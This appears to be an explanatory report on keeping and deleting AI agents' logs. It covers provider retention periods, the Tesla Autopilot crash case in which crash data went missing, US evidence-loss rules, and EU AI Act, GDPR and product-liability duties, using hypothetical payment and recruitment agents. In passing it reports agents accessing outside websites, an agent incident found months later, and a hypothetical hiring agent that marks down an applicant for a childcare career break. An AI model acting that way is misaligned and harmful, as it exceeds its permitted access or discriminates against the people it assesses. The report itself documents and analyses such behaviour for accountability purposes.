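With an operator log, the firm can answer most of its questions on day 45 under either kind of developer access. But if the supplier suspects the firm of changing the log, the provider has no copy left to check it against. Without a log, ordinary retention would have helped only if someone had noticed the error in the first month.

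For the provider's copy to be of use,

D + Q ≤ R

where D is the number of days before anyone discovers the harm, Q is the time it takes to get the provider to save the record, and R is the retention period. Here R is 30 and D is 45, so the firm is 15 days too late before it has written a letter. With Google's 55 days, it would have had ten days left. If Q were the 120 days that the publishers waited for their order, even a discovery on day 0 would be too late, unless the provider agreed to save the record in the meantime. A firm or victim that suspects harm should therefore write to the provider at once and not wait for a court.

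Early messages can be kept longer if the session continues. If this session had continued until day 20, with the software resending the whole history each time, the log of the final call could have lasted until day 50 and would still have contained the messages from day 0. The safety exceptions would probably not have preserved this record, because monitoring software would have had little reason to flag an ordinary-looking payment to a supplier.

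### Who benefits from early deletion

Once a provider has erased a conversation, a thief can't steal it and a government can't obtain it. Early deletion also keeps people's conversations out of lawsuits between strangers. Removing names from 20 million chats reduces the risk to the people who wrote them, but someone who describes an unusual illness or a small workplace may still be recognisable.

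OpenAI makes these arguments while keeping tens of billions of chats. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much. That is a little harsh, since many users want to find their old chats. But OpenAI could have offered everyone automatic deletion after a set period, which would have left far fewer conversations for the publishers to ask for.

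Early deletion can also protect a provider or operator that has something to hide. Agents' mistakes can take a long time to surface. OpenAI took about three months to discover that its agents had accessed the New South Wales website, and Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident. Both companies found out by searching old records, and would probably never have known if they had deleted everything after 30 days.

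Those records came from the companies' own agents, so keeping them longer would have little effect on the public's privacy. The same argument doesn't justify keeping every customer's chats for a year. For customers' agents, it would make more sense for the operator to keep full logs of sessions in which the agent moves money or contacts outsiders, and to keep them for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive. The provider could then delete its copy early.

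The supplier then has to depend on a log that the firm controls. Timestamped hashes would help, as they would with MJ Rathbun's personality file. The provider could keep one for each input and output after deleting the text. Short messages are easy to guess, so the provider would have to mix a long random number into each hash and give that number only to the firm. The hashes would not help if the firm had kept no log to produce.

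## Benavides v. Tesla and the missing crash data

In 2019, a Tesla in Florida killed Naibel Benavides Leon while running Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash and deleted its own copy, so her family had to depend on Tesla's records, as the supplier would have to depend on the other side's. When the family sued, Tesla maintained that it had never received the full record, which turned out to be wrong.

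### The crash and the verdict

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

McGee settled with the victims separately. The victims argued in their case against Tesla that the car was defective because Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, didn't use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and didn't brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla put all the blame on McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and so overrode the cruise control's braking. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said the car had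 given him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two amounts cover only Tesla's share of the total harm, which the jury must have valued at about $129 million.

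Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Failing that, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in early August 2026.

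### What the car sent and what it deleted

After the crash, the car's Autopilot computer packed camera video, sensor readings and other data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the system detected and what it was planning to do.

The car uploaded the file within about three minutes and received an automatic confirmation from Tesla's server. It then "unlinked" its own copy, marking the space as free to reuse. The data stays on the chip until something overwrites it, but ordinary software can no longer find it. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that this was standard practice for Teslas.

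Freeing up the space was reasonable engineering and didn't require bad faith, but it left the only easily usable copy with the company the victims were most likely to sue.

### Why the file took five years to find

The police tried to get the crash data first. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer said no and told him what to put in a letter instead. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which quotes the trial transcripts, reports that Riso then received call logs and an owner's manual but no snapshot.

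In June 2019 Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on could have destroyed the snapshot, because the machine might have installed updates over the unlinked file.

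The victims' lawyers began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records Tesla's explanation for not finding it. Tesla normally indexes a snapshot under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Its staff found some video and log data from the crash, but neither number led to a snapshot, so they concluded that the car had never sent one. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide the file, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

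In August 2024 the victims' lawyers got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol. That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory on their behalf. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The victims' experts later recovered the whole file. According to Electrek, one of them, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, also found its name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a hash of its contents.

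The victims then asked Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour. They alleged that Tesla had steered the police away from the snapshot and that somebody there had tried to delete the server's copy. The second claim had some support from a manager on the Autopilot team, who testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy, as Thadani and Siddiqui report.

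In April 2025 Bloom refused, because she was not persuaded that Tesla had "willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She called its conduct a "negligent failure" to find and produce the data in time, and ordered it to pay the victims' costs of recovering and analysing the data. Electrek treats a cover-up as established fact, which goes further than this ruling allows. But Bloom found only that the victims hadn't proved intent, and she required strong proof of it.

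The confirmation and the file details are a good model for agent records. They proved that a particular file had existed and showed who had received it, so Tesla could no longer say that the car hadn't sent one. The payment firm's software could similarly send the supplier a receipt containing the session number and a hash of the log with each payment. If the firm later said it had no log, the supplier could use the receipt to show that one had existed.

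### How each side used the recovered data

The jury watched an augmented video made from the snapshot. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The victims' lawyers had also argued before the trial that the radar detected the parked SUV from over 350 feet. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so dividing each distance by 91 gives the time left:

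| Detection | Distance | Time before impact at a steady 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| SUV, by radar (the victims' claim) | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds |
| Vehicle, in the video | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Pedestrian, in the video | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

The victims argued that the video showed the car had detected the danger, planned a path straight through it and failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Moore also testified that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, but Autopilot stayed on. That supported the victims' argument that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot could work.

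Tesla used the same video to argue that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching. The two shorter times don't help this argument much, because drivers often need about a second and a half to react. But a driver watching the road could have seen the warnings much earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the victims' own lawyers said the car went through flashing red lights and a stop sign.

The data therefore showed much of what the car did, but not whether a reasonably safe car in 2019 should have done more. The jury had to decide that from other evidence, such as evidence of what carmakers could build at the time.

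It's also unclear how much the argument over the missing file affected the verdict. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla said three witnesses had testified about nothing else. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. One of the victims' experts told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Neither the expert nor this person was on the jury, and Tesla has an interest in blaming the verdict on evidence it says the jury should never have heard.

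### When a court can punish the loss of a record

Bloom ruled under a part of Rule 37 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that deals with disobeying court orders. Rule 37(e), which deals with permanently lost electronic information, probably couldn't have applied to the snapshot, because the experts recovered it.

Rule 37(e) applies only if a party had a duty to keep the information and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and if nobody can restore or replace it. The duty begins when the party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in a guide to the rule. A vague sense that someone might sue one day is not normally enough.

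If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing record. The harshest measures require a finding that the party that lost the record acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. According to e-Discovery Team, the court can then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party at fault.

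Before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015, some courts allowed juries to draw that conclusion when a party had only been negligent. The drafters explicitly rejected this, according to The National Law Review. They reasoned that a company that destroys a record to keep it out of court probably expects it to be damaging, while a record lost through carelessness might have helped the company.

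The reasoning is sound, but it requires victims to prove why a company deleted something when the company holds most of the evidence. The milder measures help somewhat. Mondaq describes courts choosing "middle ground" remedies in early cases where the loss of evidence had caused harm but nobody had shown intent.

### An agent that deletes its history by default

Suppose the payment firm's software deletes each transcript at the end of the day, and the supplier's claim over the missing $4,200 reaches a federal court. (A claim this small would normally go to a state court, which may have different rules.) The outcome under Rule 37(e) depends on when and why the transcript disappeared:

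| What happens to Tuesday's transcript | What the court can do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The software deletes it on Tuesday night, before anyone expects a dispute | Nothing, because the firm had no duty to keep it |
| The firm still has it when the supplier threatens to sue, but nobody turns off the deletion | Order measures to cure any harm to the supplier's case |
| The firm deletes it after the threat so that the supplier can't use it | Presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the firm |
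| The firm loses its copy, but the provider still has a complete one | Nothing, because the provider's copy replaces it |

The first row matters most for stateless agents. If an agent's software erases everything at the end of each session, the evidence will usually be gone before anyone complains, and the firm will have broken no duty under this rule. A firm that wanted to avoid awkward evidence could choose that setting for all its agents before any dispute arises. Rule 37(e) doesn't require anyone to create records or to keep them in case they are needed later. Only another obligation, such as a contract or the logging duties in European law, can require that.

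Once a dispute is likely, the firm can no longer safely blame a default setting for deleting records. The rule's 2006 version generally protected parties from sanctions for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system, but the 2015 version dropped that wording. So when the supplier threatens to sue, the firm should turn off deletion for anything relevant, including the agent's memory and its later sessions with the same supplier.

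The news publishers' complaint against OpenAI is closer to the second and third rows, because the publishers allege that the company kept deleting logs after they sued. The dispute is over what OpenAI had to keep and why it deleted the rest.

### The recorder that UN rules require

One way to avoid these disputes is to require a basic record before anything goes wrong. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires a recorder in cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive in their lane without the driver's constant attention. The recorder logs serious faults and each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Entries carry the date and time, and investigators can find out which software version was running.

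Investigators must be able to read the recorder after a crash through a standard connection, and the manufacturer must protect the data against tampering. Such a connection would have helped the Highway Patrol, which had the Autopilot computer for about five years and couldn't read it. Tesla's computers may be getting harder for outsiders to read without the company's help. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

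The required record is also very limited. It doesn't include camera video, the objects the car detected or the path it planned. If McGee's car had kept this record, it could have shown whether Autopilot was on and whether the car had alerted him to take over, but it would not have shown that the car detected a pedestrian 116 feet away.

McGee's Model S didn't need one in any case, because the regulation doesn't cover driver assistance that requires the driver's constant attention, and the United States doesn't apply UN vehicle rules. US crash investigators had asked for standard data from automated systems before McGee's crash, but Fortune (2018) reported that the road safety regulator was still working on a standard with industry. Meanwhile, the investigators relied on Uber for data about one of its self-driving cars, which had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

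A similar recorder for software agents could log each session's start and end, the model version, every payment or message to an outsider, and every approval the agent requested or received. The log would be small enough to keep for years and would contain much less personal data than a full transcript. For the wrong payment, it would show which run made it and who approved it, but not why the agent paid.

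### Where agents differ from cars

A crash is obvious, and the Model S saved its snapshot because of the collision. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment when an agent makes it, so nothing would prompt the agent to save its history. Its recorder would have to run all the time, or at least during every action that could do serious harm.

The Model S also left a physical computer that the police could lock in an evidence room, and the deleted file survived on its chip. An agent that ran in a cloud container may leave nothing comparable, because the cloud company can reassign its storage to another customer within minutes. An agent that ran on its operator's own machine, as MJ Rathbun did, is more like the car, if investigators can get the machine before the operator wipes it.

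Tesla made the car, wrote its software and ran the server that held the snapshot, so the victims knew whom to ask. An agent's operator, its model provider and the companies behind its tools may each hold part of the record. One defendant is therefore less likely to have the only copy of everything, but a victim may have to make several requests, each before a different retention period runs out.

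## European rules on keeping, deleting and disclosing logs

An American company can usually set its agents to erase everything after each session, as long as it does so before anyone expects a dispute. The European Union's AI Act will prevent this for some agents by requiring companies to keep logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, limits how much personal data a company can hold and for how long. A new Product Liability Directive lets some injured people demand evidence from manufacturers.

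Suppose a warehouse company in the EU gets 12,000 job applications a year and screens them with an agent. The agent reads each application in a fresh session, compares it with the job description and scores it out of 100. A recruiter approves the rejections in batches. On 1 February 2028 the company rejects a woman whose CV shows a two-year break to look after her children. It deletes the log of her session six months later, on 1 August. On 1 October she complains that the agent marked her down for the break, which she considers sex discrimination.

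In the AI Act, the "provider" is the software vendor that sells the agent under its own name, and the "deployer" is the employer that uses it. The company that runs the underlying model may be neither.

### Six months of logs under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. According to a National Law Review summary, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, unless they profile people. An agent that scores applicants would have trouble qualifying for the exemption.

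The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, let the vendor monitor it after sale, and let the employer monitor it in use. The duty applies whether or not the agent remembers anything, so a high-risk system with a stateless agent still needs logs.

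Article 12 is vague about what a recruitment log must contain. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A line reading "application 2061, score 38, rejected" records an event, but nobody could discover from it that the agent penalises career breaks. Such a log therefore probably falls short of the article's purposes, though the Act never expressly requires the full context of each call. Technical standards should eventually settle these details, but they are late.

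*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule for vendors, requires them to keep logs for a time "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for employers. Each duty covers only logs under that company's control, so the vendor may hold them if it hosts the agent, and the employer may hold them if it runs the software itself. The model company can still offer zero data retention if the vendor or employer has the necessary record.

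Six months is a minimum, so an employer that deletes every log as soon as six months have passed may still be breaking the rules. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 19 and 26.

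It also kept an exception for older systems. A vendor that lawfully puts one copy of a recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore be using an exempt agent well into the 2030s.

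That may be less likely for agents than for other software, because vendors often replace the underlying model. The original Act treats a "significant change" as much the same as a "substantial modification", meaning one that the vendor didn't plan for in its first formal assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older agent may never have had such an assessment, so it is hard to say which changes the vendor had planned for. A vendor could argue that it had always intended to swap models. In the example, the vendor first sold the agent in January 2028, so the duties apply.

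### Agents outside the logging duties

Most of the agents in the earlier cases would fall outside these rules. The payment agent isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers. It doesn't list tests of hacking ability either. The Act also has a general exclusion for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That exclusion would probably have covered much of the testing behind the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

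The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes or built only for scientific research, but it still applies to high-risk systems released under an open-source licence. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duties as a deployer, so a hobbyist running an agent like MJ Rathbun at home wouldn't have to keep a log, even though some of these agents are among the hardest to trace.

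An employer can also bring a general agent within the rules by changing its intended purpose. If the warehouse company set up an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 could make the company the provider, with the vendor's duties as well as its own. A manager who pastes five CVs into a chatbot may create the same problem without realising it. The employer might have no log of the session, and the applicants might never learn about it.

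The employer's duty to tell people about the agent therefore matters almost as much as the duty to keep logs. Article 26 requires employers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them. An applicant who doesn't know that an agent scored her CV has little reason to ask for its log within six months.

### What the GDPR lets an employer keep

A complete log of the applicant's session would include her CV, the agent's comments on it and perhaps details about her health or family. Under the GDPR, a company can hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation). It can keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation), though the regulation doesn't set a specific time limit.

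The applicant can also ask for a copy of her data. The employer normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advises companies with short retention periods to make sure they don't erase the data while dealing with a request.

If a decision was fully automated, the applicant is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. A decision may count as fully automated even if a recruiter approved it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning would probably apply to a recruiter who approves nearly every rejection the agent proposes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people can demand an explanation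 of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An employer that has deleted the log can describe how the agent generally works, but would struggle to explain how it arrived at this applicant's score.

A company can refuse a request for erasure if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. If the applicant had asked for erasure in March, the employer could have kept the log that the AI Act requires, but that requirement wouldn't have justified keeping other data about her, such as a note in another agent's persistent memory. The exception for legal claims also doesn't let a company keep every applicant's data forever just because one of them might sue.

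The GDPR can also help people who want a company to keep their data. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require the company to keep it, even if the company no longer needs it. The company can then do little with the data except store it. If the applicant had written to the employer in month five, she could have stopped it from deleting her log in month six. Such a request is much simpler than getting a court order like the one that preserved ChatGPT conversations, and it would affect nobody else's data.

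### Whether the two laws conflict

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR, and in some cases "tension and inconsistency". She attributes this to their different purposes, since the AI Act regulates product safety and the GDPR protects a fundamental right. Each law also defers to the other on logs. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR allows data to be kept when there is a legal duty to keep it.

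For the first six months, the employer fairly clearly has a legal reason to keep the log, because the AI Act creates a specific duty to keep it and the GDPR sets no specific period that would override that duty. The employer still has to limit what goes into the log, because the duty covers only what the system needs to record for the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends a cautious reading in which companies log only what those purposes require and replace names with codes where they can.

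How long to keep logs beyond six months is harder to decide. An "appropriate" period for a recruitment agent should presumably take account of how long rejected applicants have to complain, which varies widely between countries. In Germany, an applicant normally has two months from the rejection to make a written claim for compensation for discrimination, and another three months to sue, so six months covers both. In France, the limit is five years from when the applicant discovers the discrimination, so a log deleted after six months would be missing for most of the time in which the applicant could sue.

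Keeping every full log for five years would be hard to justify, though. Suppose six of the company's 12,000 applicants complain each year. After five years, the company would hold the CVs of 60,000 people to be ready for 30 complaints. It would do better to keep different records for different periods:

| Record | Who can open it | When the employer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full session, with the CV and the agent's reasoning | A few named auditors | After six months |
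| Short decision record under a code: score, stated reasons, versions of the model and instructions, recruiter | Staff who handle complaints | When the time for claims runs out |
| List matching the codes to names | The data protection officer | After six months |
| All records about a person who has complained | Lawyers handling the dispute | When the dispute ends |

The employer could put the code in each rejection email and later delete the list of names. If an applicant complained, she could supply her code, and the employer could use it to find her record. Under the GDPR, a company that can't identify people in its data doesn't have to collect more information to do so, but it must generally respect their rights if they supply information that identifies them. The short record might still count as personal data, since an unusual career can identify someone without a name.

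This arrangement would satisfy both laws reasonably well but lose evidence. The short record might list "limited recent experience" as the reason for a low score, and only the full session could show that the agent had reasoned about the applicant's children. An employer in France might therefore have good grounds to keep full sessions somewhat longer for rejected applicants who scored close to the pass mark, or for a random sample that auditors could check for bias.

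The Omnibus lets vendors and employers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when they have no other way to do it. They must delete that data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people in the test, but it could remove data that someone the bias had already harmed would need to prove it existed. The employer should keep the overall test results, which don't have to identify anyone.

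### What data protection authorities advise on memory

Regulators have started to apply these principles to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats excessive retention and poorly separated agent memories as threats. Its recommendations include strict retention periods and switching off stored memory, but also traceability and ways to make an agent's behaviour repeatable. Letslaw, a Spanish law firm, adds that the authority wants organisations to limit memory and logs and to replace the names in their records.

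The guide asks for fewer logs and more traceability, but in different parts of the system. According to NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance*, the guide advises a "no log" or zero-retention policy for individual components, such as the language model, when an organisation uses them for several purposes. The model company would then keep nothing, while the employer would keep one controlled record of what the agent did. This arrangement fits the AI Act well, but, as with the payment firm's log, nobody outside the employer could check the record without a separately held hash.

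IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* argues that one record can serve both the GDPR and the AI Act, since the same trace can support an explanation to the applicant and the monitoring that the AI Act requires. The article also recommends separate retention periods for short-lived working memory and long-lived profiles, and proof that deletion reached any data derived from the original. A stateless agent makes this easier because it has no long-lived profile, but the organisation in charge still has to manage the logs and any copies held by outside companies. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* stresses that the organisation has to know where all of them are.

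The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also warns that memory lasting beyond a task raises the risk of unexpected data retention and use, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*. France's data protection authority calls in non-binding advice for responsibilities to be clearly assigned among the companies involved, according to TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted guidelines on chatbot memory and agents and planned to adopt them in November 2026, according to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026).

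None of this specifies how many months employers should keep a recruitment log. Joint guidelines from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board could specify this. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the final version might be ready by the end of the year.

### Evidence in product liability cases

The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. In the recruitment example, the vendor is the manufacturer. The model company could also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The employer only uses the product, so it would not normally be liable under the directive.

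Under Article 9, a person who claims compensation must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful if the evidence were several million tokens of agent transcripts.

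If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer meant to hide anything, unlike someone asking an American court for the harshest measures over lost data. Similar presumptions apply to obvious malfunctions, to products that break safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, and to claims that are likely to be right but excessively difficult to prove because of their technical complexity.

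A vendor that deleted a log on schedule, before anyone complained, no longer has it at its disposal and can't disclose it. The directive doesn't settle whether a court can treat the earlier deletion as a failure to disclose. If the employer held the log and the vendor never did, the injured person would have to rely on national rules to get it.

The injured person is in a better position if the system couldn't log at all. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of a breach that can support a presumption that the product was defective. A vendor that ignored Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore find it harder to defend a product liability claim, although the breach still has to relate to the kind of harm that occurred.

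The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Combined with the AI Act's dates, this produces three groups of recruitment agents for private employers:

| When the agent first went on the EU market | New product liability rules | AI Act logging duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 December 2026 | No, the 1985 rules still apply | Only after a significant design change |
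| From 10 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 | Yes | Only after a significant design change |
| From 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |

A person harmed by an agent in the middle group could demand evidence from the manufacturer, but the AI Act might not have required anyone to create it. Large modifications, including some software updates, can bring an older product under the new liability rules.

A directive works through national law, and 9 December 2026 is also the deadline for member states to pass it. If a country is late, an injured person can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't impose a disclosure duty that national law rules out. Claimants therefore have to check the law in force in their own country.

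### The liability proposal that would have covered applicants

Losing the chance of a job is a serious harm, but the applicant's claim almost certainly falls outside product liability. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss don't create liability on their own.

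She might have a claim if the rejection had caused diagnosed depression. But she would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the illness, and most courts would probably be sceptical. The directive is much better suited to a case like a home assistant that wipes a family's photo collection. The family could claim the cost of recovering the photos and use Article 9 to ask for the agent's log.

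In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people like the applicant. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a harm for which the directive would make compensation easier to get. Courts could have ordered vendors and employers to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk systems. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

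The proposal would have given the applicant one procedure for obtaining evidence from both companies. Without it, she has to work out her rights from several laws. The proposal wouldn't, however, have recovered a log that the employer had already deleted.

### A complaint in month eight

By 1 October 2028 the log of the applicant's session is gone. The employer has kept it for six months, the minimum under the AI Act, so the authorities would have to show that this was too short for this use. That would be difficult in Germany, where the time for claims has normally run out by then. The argument would be much stronger in France. No court has ruled on this yet, since the duty to keep logs won't apply until December 2027.

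The applicant can still complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and ask the employer to explain the agent's role and the main reasons for the decision. The Act gives her no compensation. The vendor has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the authority can still find out how the system should have worked. Any discrimination it finds may also count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

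A national equality body can also help her. Under the revised Article 77, it can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must request them from the vendor or employer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to settle the matter, the equality body can ask for a test of the system.

A test could be quite informative because the agent was stateless. The applicant has her own copy of the CV, and the vendor should know which version of the software was running. The testers would also need access to the same model, and the job description and employer's instructions from 1 February. If the agent had learned from earlier hiring decisions, they would need its memory from that day too. They could run her application 50 times with the career break and 50 times with continuous employment. If the average score rose from 38 with the break to 61 without it, and the pass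 mark was 50, they would have good evidence that the agent penalises career breaks. They couldn't prove that it did so on 1 February, since its output varies.

The GDPR entitles her to a copy of whatever the employer still has, perhaps including the final score, the recruiter's emails and the short decision record. If the employer has nothing left, it can truthfully tell her so. She can complain to the data protection authority if she thinks the employer handled her data unlawfully, and she can claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her. But the GDPR normally requires old personal data to be deleted on schedule, so the deletion alone would be a poor basis for a claim.

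Her best route to compensation is ordinary discrimination law, if she is still in time:

| Law | If she complains in month five | If she complains in month eight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The authority can ask for the log | The authority can use documents and tests |
| GDPR | She can get her data from the log and stop its deletion | She can get only the data that remains |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim for discrimination | No claim for discrimination |
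| Discrimination law in Germany | Normally too late, unless she claimed in writing within two months | Normally too late to sue, even if she claimed in writing within two months |
| Discrimination law in France | She can sue with the log | She can sue without the log |

EU discrimination law reduces the harm that a missing log does to a rejected job applicant's claim. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it treated her fairly. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no general right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

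A court might well treat scheduled deletion more leniently than a refusal to disclose. But if the test results were enough to shift the burden of proof, the employer would have to explain the score of 38, and the log it deleted in August might have been its best defence.
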